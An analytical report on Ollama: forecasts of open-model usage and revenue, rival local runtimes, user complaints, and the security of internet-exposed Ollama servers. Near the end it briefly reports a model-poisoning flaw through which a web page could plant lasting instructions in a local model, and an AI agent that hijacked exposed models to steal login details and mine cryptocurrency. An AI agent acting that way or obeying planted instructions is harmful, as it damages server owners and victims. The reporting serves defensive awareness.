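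OpenRouter hardly affects the result. If open models had 50 per cent of the other tokens, their share of the total would be about 50 per cent. Nobody has published a reliable figure for their share of those tokens, which far outnumber OpenRouter's. Tunguz, who has every reason to promote open models, still described them as "a fraction of overall inference" in the same post that gave the 69.1 per cent figure.

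Fireworks, which hosts open models, provides some evidence of heavy use outside the routers. It was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is more than OpenRouter's daily average in late November, and twice what OpenAI sold through its API at the end of March. OpenAI's volume has probably grown since March, and the comparison excludes ChatGPT. Even so, the size of this one host suggests that open models have a substantial share of API traffic.

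Tokens that people generate on their own computers rarely appear in any count. A local model works without contacting its developer or a router, so nobody receives a record unless the user's software sends one. The same applies when a bank or hospital runs an open model on its own servers. Nearly all of these uncounted tokens come from open models, so counting them would raise the open share.

Personal computers probably wouldn't raise it by much, though. If Morgan's "trillions of tokens per day" for Ollama means 2 trillion, that is a twentieth of what Fireworks processed in August, and the figure may include Ollama's cloud. Companies' own servers could matter more, since they have faster chips and can run agents day and night.

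On this evidence, open models could well generate a supermajority of the tokens that developers buy through APIs by mid-2028. A supermajority of all the world's tokens is much less certain, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own apps mostly on their own closed models and have little reason to switch. For Fenton's forecast to come true, agents running on open models would have to outgrow all of those apps.

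### Most of the tokens, a third of the money

Even if Fenton is right about tokens, closed models could still earn most of the money. Suppose the world uses 100 million tokens, and open models process 70 million of them at $1 per million. Closed models process the other 30 million at $5 per million. Open models bring in $70 and closed models $150, so the open share of revenue is:

**70 ÷ (70 + 150) ≈ 32%**

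Vercel's August figures imply an even larger price gap. If open models account for 56 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of spending, a token from an open model costs about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. The table shows what different token shares would be worth at each price.

| Open models' share of tokens | Revenue share at one fifth of the closed price | Revenue share at one eighth |
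|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 11% |
| 70% | 32% | 23% |
| 80% | 44% | 33% |
| 90% | 64% | 53% |

At one fifth of the price, open models need about 83 per cent of the tokens to earn half the revenue. A forecast by an investor in open models therefore looks more favourable when it measures tokens rather than revenue. In July, Anthropic took 65 per cent of Vercel's spending with 30 per cent of the tokens. Its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June.

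The revenue from open models could still be large, because the market is growing quickly. Total spending through Vercel rose 37 per cent in July, while open models' share of it more than doubled.

### What could stop the shift?

Closed developers could pull further ahead. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes a breakthrough, then loses its lead as others work out how it did it. Another breakthrough before 2028 could send the most valuable work back to closed models for months. Many of the comparisons above also predate the newest closed models. By early November, Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, listed Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra among the models its customers used.

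The prices of open and closed models could also converge. OpenAI has shown that it will cut the price of a small model sharply, and on 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level. Mozilla calls this the first rise in an open model's list price. The rise doesn't seem to have slowed the shift to open models on Vercel's service. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token there fell 23.2 per cent in August, and the open share continued to rise afterwards.

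The speed of the shift is a reason for doubt, because customers who switched to open models within three months could leave just as quickly. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40 per cent in April to 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1 per cent to a quarter. By November, a model's half-life on the service was six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026). Vercel's first *AI Gateway production index* found that users of open models had no loyalty to particular developers. They may also switch to a closed model if it is cheaper and better.

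The opposite danger appeared in June, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Customers couldn't use it from 12 June until 1 July. Nobody can take back a model that a company has already downloaded, which is a strong argument for open weights. Yet the suspension did Anthropic little visible harm. Daily use of Fable 5 on Vercel's service soon returned to its earlier level, although nine in ten of the teams using it in July hadn't used it before.

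### What if the Chinese developers stop releasing weights?

Most of the popular open models come from a few Chinese companies. In August, eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. By late November, one DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, was processing 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion weekly tokens, or 31 per cent. A change of policy at one company could therefore undo much of the shift to open models.

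These companies have reasons to hold models back. A developer that publishes its weights pays for the training, then watches other hosts sell the same model. The more it could charge for the model, the more it loses by letting others host it. That loss is small while a model earns almost nothing, but Moonshot's share of Vercel's spending quadrupled in July, to 2.3 per cent. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but already withholds some. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

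Governments could also intervene. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in September that Washington had recently debated a ban on Chinese models and decided against it. Some Western companies and government offices may avoid these models even without a ban.

If developers stopped releasing open models, the existing ones would keep working but would soon be outdated. In July, 81 per cent of Vercel's tokens ran on models that the service had not offered six months earlier. A company that uses a model to sort invoices could keep an old one for years, but programmers would probably switch to newer models within months.

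American developers could fill part of the gap. Nvidia, Meta, Reflection and Thinking Machines all released open models in 2026, and Nvidia has an especially good reason to continue because it sells chips that people use to run them. So far, none has come close to DeepSeek's volume on OpenRouter. Without the Chinese releases, the outcome Fenton forecasts would probably come well after 2028, even if people kept using open models.

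### Would Ollama gain if the forecast came true?

More use of open models would help Ollama only if the company got a share of the paid work. Tunguz, for example, is one of its greatest enthusiasts, but he sends only complex tasks to Ollama's cloud and does the rest on his own machine, so most of his work brings the company no revenue.

The newest large models should push more people towards data centres. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, so at 4.5 bits each its weights take up about 1,575 GB, more than any laptop can hold. But every other host has access to the same weights, including Fireworks, the big cloud companies and Moonshot. Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and changing hosts is often nearly as easy. When many companies sell an identical product, competition tends to bring the price down towards the cost of the GPUs, and Ollama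 rents its GPUs from others.

Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter, which connects developers to other companies' models, saw its revenue per token fall by about 60 per cent as Chinese open models grew to more than half of its usage. Volume nearly tripled, so total revenue still rose. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August, which suggests that such a business can be worth a lot even with thin margins.

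Ollama's best advantage is that millions of developers already have its software and can start using its cloud without learning a new tool. According to The Next Web, Ollama's partnerships with model developers and chipmakers also give it new models on the day of release, which matters when customers change models every few weeks. Tunguz says Ollama's cloud is "twice as fast as others". If so, that speed would be a better reason to pay Ollama than the models.

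Ollama also doesn't need open models to win a supermajority. At the median open price of $0.352 per million tokens, it would bring in $100 million a year in revenue by selling about 0.8 trillion tokens a day, which is 2 per cent of Fireworks' daily volume in August. Real prices may be much lower, because agents reuse cached text and customers favour the cheapest models. At a tenth of the median price, Ollama would need to sell nearly 8 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of Fireworks' August volume, and it would have to pay for the GPUs out of that revenue.

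## What could make developers leave Ollama for another tool?

A developer can leave Ollama in under an hour. Many programs that work with it send requests in OpenAI's format to port 11434 on the user's machine, and llama.cpp's server accepts the same format. The programmer Simon Willison published the two commands a Mac user needs. The first installs llama.cpp, and the second downloads a 12 GB version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and serves it on port 8080. The download takes about 16 minutes on a 100-megabit connection. The user then only has to change the address and model name in each program's settings.

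The licences don't prevent developers from switching either. Other sites offer the same weights for free, and llama.cpp, like Ollama, uses the MIT licence. That licence also lets anyone copy Ollama's code and publish a competing version, provided they keep the copyright notice.

### What the other local tools are for

Most of the alternatives do a somewhat different job from Ollama, so plenty of people have more than one of them installed.

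| Tool | Main use | Why someone might still prefer Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, used directly | Full control over how a model runs | Fewer settings to learn |
| LM Studio | Browsing models and chatting in a graphical program | Its code is open source |
| Jan | Chatting in an open-source desktop program | Better suited to running underneath other programs |
| MLX | Writing AI software for Apple's chips | Needs no programming and works on ordinary PCs |
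| vLLM | Serving many people from a company's GPUs | Much easier to set up on a laptop |
| Docker Model Runner | Running models alongside Docker containers | Doesn't need Docker |

llama.cpp is the closest substitute, and it has become easier to use. On Hacker News, a forum that Y Combinator runs, one user explained in July that its server can keep every model's settings in one file, switch between models from a menu and unload those that sit idle. Ollama used to have a clear advantage in all of this. The same user said that tuning the settings made Gemma 4 31B more than seven times faster on a laptop. Part of that gain came from having the software guess several tokens ahead. Few people will spend an evening on such tuning, but those who do have a good reason to leave.

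SiliconANGLE describes LM Studio as the usual choice for exploring models in a graphical interface, while developers tend to run Ollama in the background for scripts and apps. However, LM Studio's code is closed, as Mozilla.ai's *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* points out, so it is a poor fit for anyone who leaves Ollama for not being open enough. A third option, llamafile, packs a model and llama.cpp into one file that runs without installation. The file fits on a USB stick and will still work if every company involved disappears. The Mozilla.ai article, written by someone who works on llamafile, acknowledges that switching between models is clumsier than with Ollama.

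vLLM takes users from Ollama at a particular moment, when a team's experiment becomes a product. Serving many people at once is efficient because each reading of the weights can produce a token for every waiting user. If 20 people share a server, it can read the weights once and write 20 tokens. Ollama has been slow to develop this ability. Its engine for Apple's chips began handling several requests at once only in version 0.40.17, on 21 November 2026, according to Releasebot. A team could be perfectly happy with Ollama on its laptops and still choose vLLM for its servers.

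Docker, the founders' former employer, added Docker Model Runner to Docker Desktop in 2025. It downloads models from Docker's online library and has commands much like Ollama's. A company that already pays for Docker Desktop can use it without approving another supplier.

A larger threat may come from llama.cpp's developers. The core team joined Hugging Face in February 2026 and planned to invest in packaging and ease of use, which Willison (2026) noted it had mostly left to Ollama and LM Studio. The team had already released LlamaBarn, a small Mac app for running local models. Ollama grew because llama.cpp was powerful but awkward to use. If the developers make it simple, with the backing of Hugging Face and its library of open models, the largest available, Ollama will have to give users other reasons to stay.

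### Is Ollama slower than llama.cpp?

Complaints about Ollama's speed are common, but the numbers behind them are weak. The most damaging ones appear in Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a long attack on the company that circulated in April 2026. It reports that llama.cpp runs at 161 tokens a second and Ollama at 89 on the same model and hardware, but doesn't say which model or hardware. *Ollama in 2026* (2026), a blog post much more favourable to Ollama, estimates that llama.cpp is 5 to 25 per cent faster for people willing to run it themselves.

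Developers running agents would notice the difference between the two estimates. At 89 tokens a second, an agent needs 112 seconds to write 10,000 tokens. A program 25 per cent faster would take 90 seconds, and one running at 161 tokens a second would take 62. Someone reading a chat reply would barely notice, since all three speeds are far faster than a person reads.

In a fair speed test between Ollama and llama.cpp, both programs have to load the same file, use the same context length and put the same share of the model on the GPU. Willison ran gpt-oss-20b through llama.cpp on an M2 MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, and it produced about 82 tokens a second. His command set the context to the model's full length, put every layer on the GPU and processed prompts in batches of up to 2,048 tokens. He timed only llama.cpp, but anyone with a similar Mac could complete the comparison by running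 the model in Ollama with the same context length, instead of Ollama's default, which may be much shorter.

The figure of 89 tokens a second also predates version 0.30, which put llama.cpp itself back inside Ollama in June 2026. Both programs now run GGUF models on the same engine, so an 80 per cent gap would be surprising unless their settings differed.

Settings can matter a lot, though. If a mixture-of-experts model is too big for a laptop's GPU, llama.cpp lets users keep the experts in main memory and the busier parts of the model on the GPU. In the July Hacker News thread, a user reported getting 40 tokens a second this way from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and complained that Ollama had ignored a request for the same option for a year. Ollama now contains llama.cpp, so it probably lacks only a setting to turn this on. For someone with a modest graphics card, that setting could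 matter more than any difference in the general speed tests.

### What keeps people using Ollama

Many users stay because Ollama takes care of small nuisances. In *Ollama's new app*, Willison (2025) called Ollama one of his favourite ways to run local models because it made downloading them easy and managed memory sensibly. A rival can copy these features, but users who have no trouble with Ollama have little reason to look for an alternative.

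Software that other developers build to work with Ollama gives users a stronger reason to stay. A commenter in the July thread was annoyed that two programs, Murmure and the browser extension Page Assist, worked without extra setup only with Ollama. Their developers had chosen the most popular runtime, and that choice gives new users a reason to install it, making it even more popular. Programs written for Ollama's own API also take more work to move to another tool than programs written for OpenAI's format. Another commenter therefore advised using Ollama's services only through an industry-standard API.

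Ollama has worked hard on these connections. It added OpenAI's format in February 2024 and Anthropic's in January 2026. A week later it released `ollama launch`, which sets up coding agents. According to Releasebot, in November alone the company added Moonshot's Kimi Code to the command, corrected Claude Code's output limit for cloud models, and changed how Ollama connects to ChatGPT's desktop app. Someone has to make dozens of such repairs a month as the agents change. A volunteer project might struggle to keep this up, so it is one of the better uses of investors' money.

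Ollama users can also switch between a small local model and a huge one in a data centre without changing tools. One defender in the thread liked the $20 plan because his own computer could not run GLM-5.2. People who use both kinds of model get more from Ollama than they would from llama.cpp plus a separate cloud account.

Ollama's reputation for having models on release day is less solid. It has partnerships with model developers, including OpenAI, whose gpt-oss it offered at launch in August 2025. According to Sleeping Robots, users had to wait for Ollama to package other models, although volunteers usually put GGUF versions on Hugging Face within hours. Those volunteers also offer more levels of quantization than Ollama's library, which typically had two. Ollama later let users run a model straight from Hugging Face by typing its address, which removes much of the wait.

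Sleeping Robots and Mozilla.ai both argue that Ollama traps people by the way it stores models. Mozilla.ai describes the weights as being in "a format only one tool understands". That is an overstatement for GGUF models, because the large file in Ollama's folder is normally still a GGUF file. Ollama replaces its name with a long hash, so other programs can't find it without help. A determined user can identify each file from the manifest, and everyone else can download the model again. Someone with 300 GB of models might put that off for a while, but it won't keep many people on Ollama permanently.

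### The complaints, and which ones Ollama has fixed

Ollama attracts unusual hostility for a free program. Y Combinator owns shares in the company, yet commenters on its forum mostly responded to the funding round by recommending other tools. Their main complaints go back as far as 2024.

| Complaint | Raised | State of the matter in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads left out llama.cpp's licence notice | Early 2024 | Unclear |
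| Ollama gave llama.cpp too little credit | April 2024 | Much improved since June 2026 |
| Small models carried the name DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Unfixed when critics checked in 2026 |
| The desktop app's code was private | July 2025 | Fixed in November 2025 |
| The paid cloud drew effort from the free tool | Summer 2025 | Disputed |
| Default settings misled users | By March 2026 | Partly fixed in November 2026 |

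According to Sleeping Robots, Ollama's README, the introductory page of its code, went more than a year without mentioning llama.cpp, the project Ollama relied on for most of its work. In April 2024 a user formally asked for an acknowledgement, and another user wrote one within hours. Chiang eventually added a line at the bottom of the page naming llama.cpp and its founder, Georgi Gerganov. The team said it spent much of its time "fixing and patching" llama.cpp and planned to move to its own engines.

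In mid-2025 Ollama replaced llama.cpp with a new engine, keeping only GGML, the library of mathematical operations beneath llama.cpp. Ollama wanted more stability, since llama.cpp changes quickly. Sleeping Robots says the new engine brought back bugs that llama.cpp had fixed long before, and that some models, including gpt-oss-20b, failed in Ollama while running well elsewhere. A year later Ollama returned to llama.cpp. The notes for a May 2026 test version, which PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp* (2026) quotes, describe a change to "directly support llama.cpp instead of building on top of GGML". When the finished version came out in June, Ollama thanked Gerganov and the llama.cpp maintainers by name.

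This confirms the critics' technical complaint, but it also makes their account out of date. Ollama also now has the MLX engine and wrote much of its code, so critics can no longer say that all its inference comes from llama.cpp. The July funding post still annoyed people in the thread, who saw it as another missed chance to credit Gerganov. Fewer people read an acknowledgement in a technical post than one in a $65 million funding announcement.

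llama.cpp's MIT licence has few requirements, but one is that its copyright and permission notices "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Early in 2024, a user pointed out that Ollama's ready-to-run downloads contained llama.cpp's compiled code without its notice. More than 400 days later, the maintainers had not replied.

Commenters argued both sides in a May 2025 Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage. Ollama included the notice with its source code, and its defenders thought that was enough, or nearly so. They argued that no court had ruled on whether the wording covers compiled programs and that many small projects ignore the point. Others replied that a compiled copy is plainly still a copy, and that companies routinely meet the requirement with a single text file. The second reading is more natural, and complying would have taken Ollama almost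 no effort. But Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, who comments as antirez, was probably right that Gerganov deserved more credit but that there was no serious licensing problem. Neither the thread nor Sleeping Robots mentions a correction to the downloads.

**The closed desktop app.** Ollama released its graphical app for Mac and Windows on 30 July 2025. According to Sleeping Robots, the developers wrote it in a private repository and released it without a licence. The download button was next to a link to the open-source code on GitHub, so visitors could easily assume they were getting the same program. Users asked for the code, and the maintainers were silent for months before adding it to the public project in November. This fully fixed the problem, but the delay convinced some people that Ollama publishes code only under pressure.

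In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. It also released much smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families that it had trained on R1's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek put "Distill" in the smaller models' names, but Ollama listed them all as DeepSeek-R1. Anyone who typed `ollama run deepseek-r1` got one of the smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, rather than R1 itself.

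At 4.5 bits per weight, the real R1 needs about 377 GB and the small distilled model needs 4.5 GB. People posted that they were running R1 on a home computer and then wondered why it performed so badly. Ollama closed two requests to separate the models, marking both as duplicates, and in 2026 Sleeping Robots found that the short name still led to a distilled model. This complaint is the hardest to excuse, because the correct names already existed and beginners were the most likely to be fooled. Ollama needed a short name for a model that fits on an ordinary computer, and `deepseek-r1-distill` would have been an accurate one.

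**Default settings.** Ollama's short default context can make a good model perform badly. When a conversation outgrows the context, the runtime drops some of the text, and an agent may lose its original instructions without any error message. On 27 March 2026, Ollama's programmers added a warning for people who started a coding agent with a local context below 64,000 tokens, and called it a stop-gap, according to a copy of the project's *Commit graph*. The same log shows that the next day they reversed a change to context-length warnings, apparently this one.

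Releasebot lists firmer fixes in November. Version 0.40.16 stopped one of the OpenAI-style interfaces from silently cutting long inputs by default. Before version 0.40.14, if a program using OpenAI's format didn't specify a temperature or top-p, Ollama set both to 1.0, even when the model's publisher had packaged different values. The same model could therefore behave differently in Ollama's own chat and in a coding tool. Some models also kept reasoning step by step after a request to turn that off. Since version 0.40.17, they use the lowest reasoning level they support.

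Sleeping Robots also complained that when Ollama did not recognise the template inside a GGUF file, it fell back on one with no markers. The model then received text in a form it had not been trained on. Version 0.30 was meant to run more outside models without such problems, including those from the popular publisher Unsloth.

**The paid cloud.** In the summer of 2025 Ollama launched Turbo, an early form of its paid cloud. A blogger objected in *Ollama Enshittification* (2025) that Turbo required users to sign in and that features of the Mac app now depended on the company's servers. "Enshittification" is the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the way online services get worse as their owners try to make more money from them. When Morgan and Fenton announced the funding, they told reporters that the free desktop app had not changed and that the cloud only adds models too big to run at home,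 according to The Next Web.

The first half of that answer isn't literally true, since Ollama has replaced the app's engine and added a good deal to the app. But they can fairly claim that local use is still free and unlimited and needs no account. The company has also kept improving it. In June 2026 Ollama published four blog posts, three about running models better on people's own machines and one about Nvidia's large Nemotron 3 Ultra. The release notes for November also mostly cover work on local models and integrations.

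The critics have a better case about priorities. Ollama had only 14 employees in July, so it could not build everything, and it earns money only when people use its cloud. Without an option for splitting models between GPU and main memory, more people have a reason to pay for cloud models. There is no evidence that Ollama held the option back for that purpose, but users will keep suspecting that motive whenever a local feature takes a year.

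### Cloud rivals with more money

Ollama's cloud service competes with companies that offer only cloud services. SiliconANGLE describes Fireworks as a specialist in very fast responses, and Together and Groq as having large catalogues with the newest models reliably available. Groq is also known for speed, which it gets from chips it designs itself. OpenRouter passes each request to one of many hosts, so a customer can avoid one that is slow or expensive.

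Ollama's advantage over other cloud hosts is continuity between the laptop and the cloud. That matters a lot to someone who moves between the two all day, but not to a company whose software only calls the cloud. Such a company will choose a host based on speed, reliability and price, and prices are easier to compare now that Ollama charges by the token. It may also need structured outputs, which Ollama's cloud lacks.

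Some newer rivals have far more to spend than Ollama. In September 2026, Gimlet Labs announced that it had raised $300 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing Gimlet's Series B*). The round was 4.6 times the size of Ollama's Series B and came just over five months after Gimlet's Series A.

Gimlet runs each model on several kinds of chip, so it can process prompts on one that calculates quickly and generate answers on one with faster memory. Asgar and colleagues say this makes large models 5 to 10 times faster for the same electrical power. They also report billions of dollars in contracted revenue, which customers may not have paid yet.

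Both rounds are Series Bs, but they have little else in common. Gimlet manages hundreds of megawatts of data-centre capacity and works with leading AI developers, so it needs enormous amounts of equipment before it can serve its customers. Ollama rents its GPUs and sells mainly to individual programmers who found it through a free download. Its smaller round doesn't mean investors thought less of it.

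Inferact, which raised $150 million in January, is a closer match to Ollama because it is also trying to build a business on a free runtime, vLLM. But vLLM's typical user is a company that already spends heavily on GPUs and will pay to reduce that spending, while Ollama's typical user chose it partly to avoid paying to run models.

### What happened when Docker began to charge

Docker had the same difficulty a decade earlier. Its containers changed how programmers work, and millions of people used its tools for free, but the company struggled to make money from them. Its system for managing containers across many servers lost to Kubernetes, which Google had started. In November 2019, Docker sold its enterprise business to Mirantis.

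Docker then turned to Docker Desktop, which had grown out of Morgan and Chiang's work, to make money. On 31 August 2021, after the two had left, Docker announced that companies with more than 250 employees or more than $10 million in annual revenue would have to pay for the program, starting at $5 per user per month. They had until the end of January 2022 to comply. Individuals, small businesses and schools could keep using it for free.

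Some developers still resent Docker for charging large companies to use Docker Desktop. In the 2025 thread about Ollama's licence notice, copied on frontpage, one called Docker's change a "massive rug pull". Another replied that a company everyone used and hardly anyone paid was bound to change something, and that its real mistake was giving short notice. In the July 2026 thread, people were still recommending Podman and OrbStack, two alternatives to Docker Desktop. Yet Ollama says Docker Desktop has more than ten million users today, so it still has many users despite the charge.

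Ollama is in a similar position to Docker before 2021. It has a popular free program on desktops in most of the Fortune 500, and every one of those companies is well above Docker's thresholds. Suppose 1 million of its roughly 10 million monthly developers work at companies that size, and one in five of those ended up with a paid licence at Docker's lowest price:

**200,000 × $5 × 12 = $12 million a year**

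Ollama could bring in the same amount by selling its $20 Pro plan to 50,000 people, or one in 200 of its monthly developers. It would have to pay for the GPUs they use, so the profit would be smaller, but nobody would lose anything they now have for free. The best reason to think Ollama won't follow Docker's example is that Docker had no comparable service to sell to people whose computers weren't powerful enough.

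Ollama would also find it harder than Docker did to tighten its terms. Docker Desktop was never open source, so Docker could change the terms and leave large companies to pay, break the rules or switch. Ollama has published its program under the MIT licence, including the desktop app since November 2025. It could put future versions under stricter terms, but it can't take back the ones already released, so somebody could publish the last MIT-licensed version under a new name the same day.

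A copy of Ollama's code would not include its registry, which runs on the company's servers and costs money to operate. Docker had the same expense, and in November 2020, before it changed Docker Desktop's licence, it limited how often people could download from its library without paying. Ollama could set a similar limit at any time without changing its licence. The limit would first affect automated servers that fetch the same model every day. Most other people could get their models from Hugging Face instead, and might then question whether they still needed Ollama.

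## What risks come with running models outside a provider's control?

Ollama's local server doesn't require a password, so anyone who can reach it can use it. By default it listens only at 127.0.0.1 (localhost), so other machines can't connect. To use a model from a second machine, someone can set `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all of the computer's network addresses. At home, the router usually blocks connections from outside. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall, the same change lets anyone on the internet use Ollama.

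Some people expose their servers without changing that setting. In *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that Ollama's example Docker command also makes the port reachable from other machines. Docker's traffic bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall, so an owner who has blocked the port there may wrongly believe the server is safe.

A stranger who finds an open server can run its models, copy them or add new ones, while the owner pays for the electricity or the rented GPU.

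### How many servers are open to strangers?

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published the largest study, *Silent Brothers*, in January 2026. It worked with Censys, which scans the internet's public addresses. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million sightings of Ollama on 175,108 hosts, or machines reachable from the internet, in 130 countries.

Far fewer were open at any one time. About 36 per cent of the hosts appeared only once. Another 13 per cent, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of the sightings. Dividing the sightings by the number of days gives an upper limit for the average day:

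**7.23 million ÷ 293 ≈ 24,700 hosts**

Home connections also change their internet addresses from time to time, so the scans may have counted some computers more than once.

China had just over 30 per cent of the hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. The United States and Germany were also among the leading countries. By one classification, 56 per cent of the hosts were on telecom companies' networks, which include home broadband. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts, which makes their owners hard to find and warn.

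Researchers at the network equipment company Cisco had reported a much smaller number in September 2025, when they searched Shodan, an index of connected devices, and found 1,139 Ollama servers. They sent test questions, and models on 214 of the servers answered. The other 925 had no model ready, but a stranger could have added one. In the same month, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) put the number of public hosts at 10,600, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two questions.

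| Study | Period | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | reported September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, reported January 2026 | 175,108 in total |
| Cyera | May 2026 | about 300,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The 300,000 figure comes from *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning by the security company Cyera about a flaw it had found, and is probably too high for any single moment. In July 2026, Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI software of any kind, according to Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (2026). The most common program, the automation tool n8n, was on 113,926 of them, more than twice as many as the next. If Censys included Ollama in that count, it found at most about 57,000 open Ollama servers.

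The Censys total for all AI software had risen 63 per cent in nine months, so the wider problem is growing. The studies of Ollama differed too much in method to show whether its share of the problem is also growing.

### What could the open servers do?

SentinelLABS also queried the hosts for their models' capabilities. More than 48 per cent listed tool calling, which lets a model request an action such as running code or searching files. About 26 per cent had models that reason step by step, and 22 per cent had models that read images.

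SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools and open access the most serious risk, but the 48 per cent figure doesn't measure how common that risk is. The tool-calling label means only that a model can generate requests to use tools. Ollama normally returns each request to the program that called it, and that program decides whether to carry it out. A stranger who calls the server directly would therefore receive a tool request but no access to the owner's files. The danger arises when the owner has also put an agent or a document search system on the internet, which the label doesn't indicate.

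The clearest evidence of intrusion comes from the security company Rapid7, whose scan Cornelißen describes. Of the 7,675 open servers Rapid7 found on 10 November 2026, 4,209, or 54.8 per cent, had signs of outside access in their lists of models. On 3,091 servers, the lists contained odd labels that strangers appear to have left as markers, some of them months earlier. On 1,190 servers, some of which may also have had markers, the lists included models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. The real models are closed and can't run on Ollama, so these were presumably small models given those names.

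The entries on 55 servers contained the locations of sensitive files, such as password files and cloud settings. This shows that the intruders wanted these files, but not whether they obtained them.

Ollama's paid service adds a financial risk. About 79 per cent of the servers listed at least one cloud model. If a server's owner was signed in, a stranger could use the owner's cloud account without breaking any security. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it doesn't know how many owners were signed in.

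Attackers find new servers quickly. Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, put 14 decoy AI servers online in late October 2026, some of them posing as Ollama. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, according to Lenhard's *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026). Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, or about 1,090 a day each. Only about 6 per cent of the addresses sent requests for generated text, and roughly three quarters of all requests just checked what was on the server. An earlier set of decoys, run by the security company GreyNoise, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts thought most of that activity was also reconnaissance, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026).

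*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

### Flaws in Ollama and the software around it

An open server becomes much more dangerous when its software has a flaw. The worst such flaw disclosed in 2026, Bleeding Llama, scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. A mistake in how Ollama processed model files let anyone who could reach the server read parts of its memory, which could include other people's prompts, system messages and the passwords that connect Ollama to other services. Coding agents made this worse because they pass the contents of a company's files through the server's memory.

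Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw by checking that a model file contains the stated amount of data. The fix was available before Cyera published its warning on 5 May. Cyera advised owners of exposed servers to update and then replace any passwords or keys that might have leaked, since an update can't recover stolen data. Cyera also said that Ollama listens on all network addresses by default. That contradicts Ollama's documentation for ordinary installations, though it is close to what happens with the Docker example.

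Two other flaws affected automatic updates on Windows. Ollama did not check the digital signature that shows an update is genuine, although it did on Macs, and it let a false update put files in the wrong folder. Together, these flaws could have let an attacker run a program every time the user logged in. They are much harder to exploit than Bleeding Llama because the attacker must control the source of the updates.

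The security firm Striga disclosed the updater flaws on 27 January 2026, and they were still unpatched when it published the details after 90 days, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, listed versions up to 0.17.5 as vulnerable, but Striga said the problem continued up to 0.22.0. Users were advised to turn off automatic updates, which left them to install other security fixes themselves.

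The flaws with 2025 CVE numbers seem milder. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, mentions two (CVE-2025-1975 and CVE-2025-66959) that let an attacker crash a server with a specially made model file.

Keeping Ollama up to date doesn't protect against mistakes in other programs. On Windows, Nvidia's agent software NemoClaw left Ollama reachable without a login, so a malicious web page could have planted lasting instructions in a user's model (The Hacker News, *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that Nvidia fixed the problem in August. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers at the DEF CON hacker conference that month also presented ten flaws in llama.cpp, some of them critical. Ollama has relied on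 llama.cpp for GGUF models since June, so its users need Ollama to pass on fixes quickly.

### What does local use leave on a computer?

People often choose a local model for privacy. Ollama says it does not see local prompts, but Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded Ollama's traffic and identified three other ways information can escape: open APIs, the 0.0.0.0 setting, and usage data that connected programs send to their makers. Conversations can also leave a record on the disk, even if they are never sent over the internet.

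Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested what an investigator could recover from Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. He set up each program on clean Windows and Linux virtual machines and copied the disks before and after use. He gave each program the same ten prompts, some with unusual keywords that would be easy to search for, then shut the machine down and examined the disk.

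| Program and method of use | What the main history files contained |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | All prompts and replies, with times and model names |
| Ollama, prompts typed in the terminal | All prompts, but no replies |
| Ollama, requests through its API | No prompts |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the command | The prompts, in the terminal's own history |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat | No prompts |

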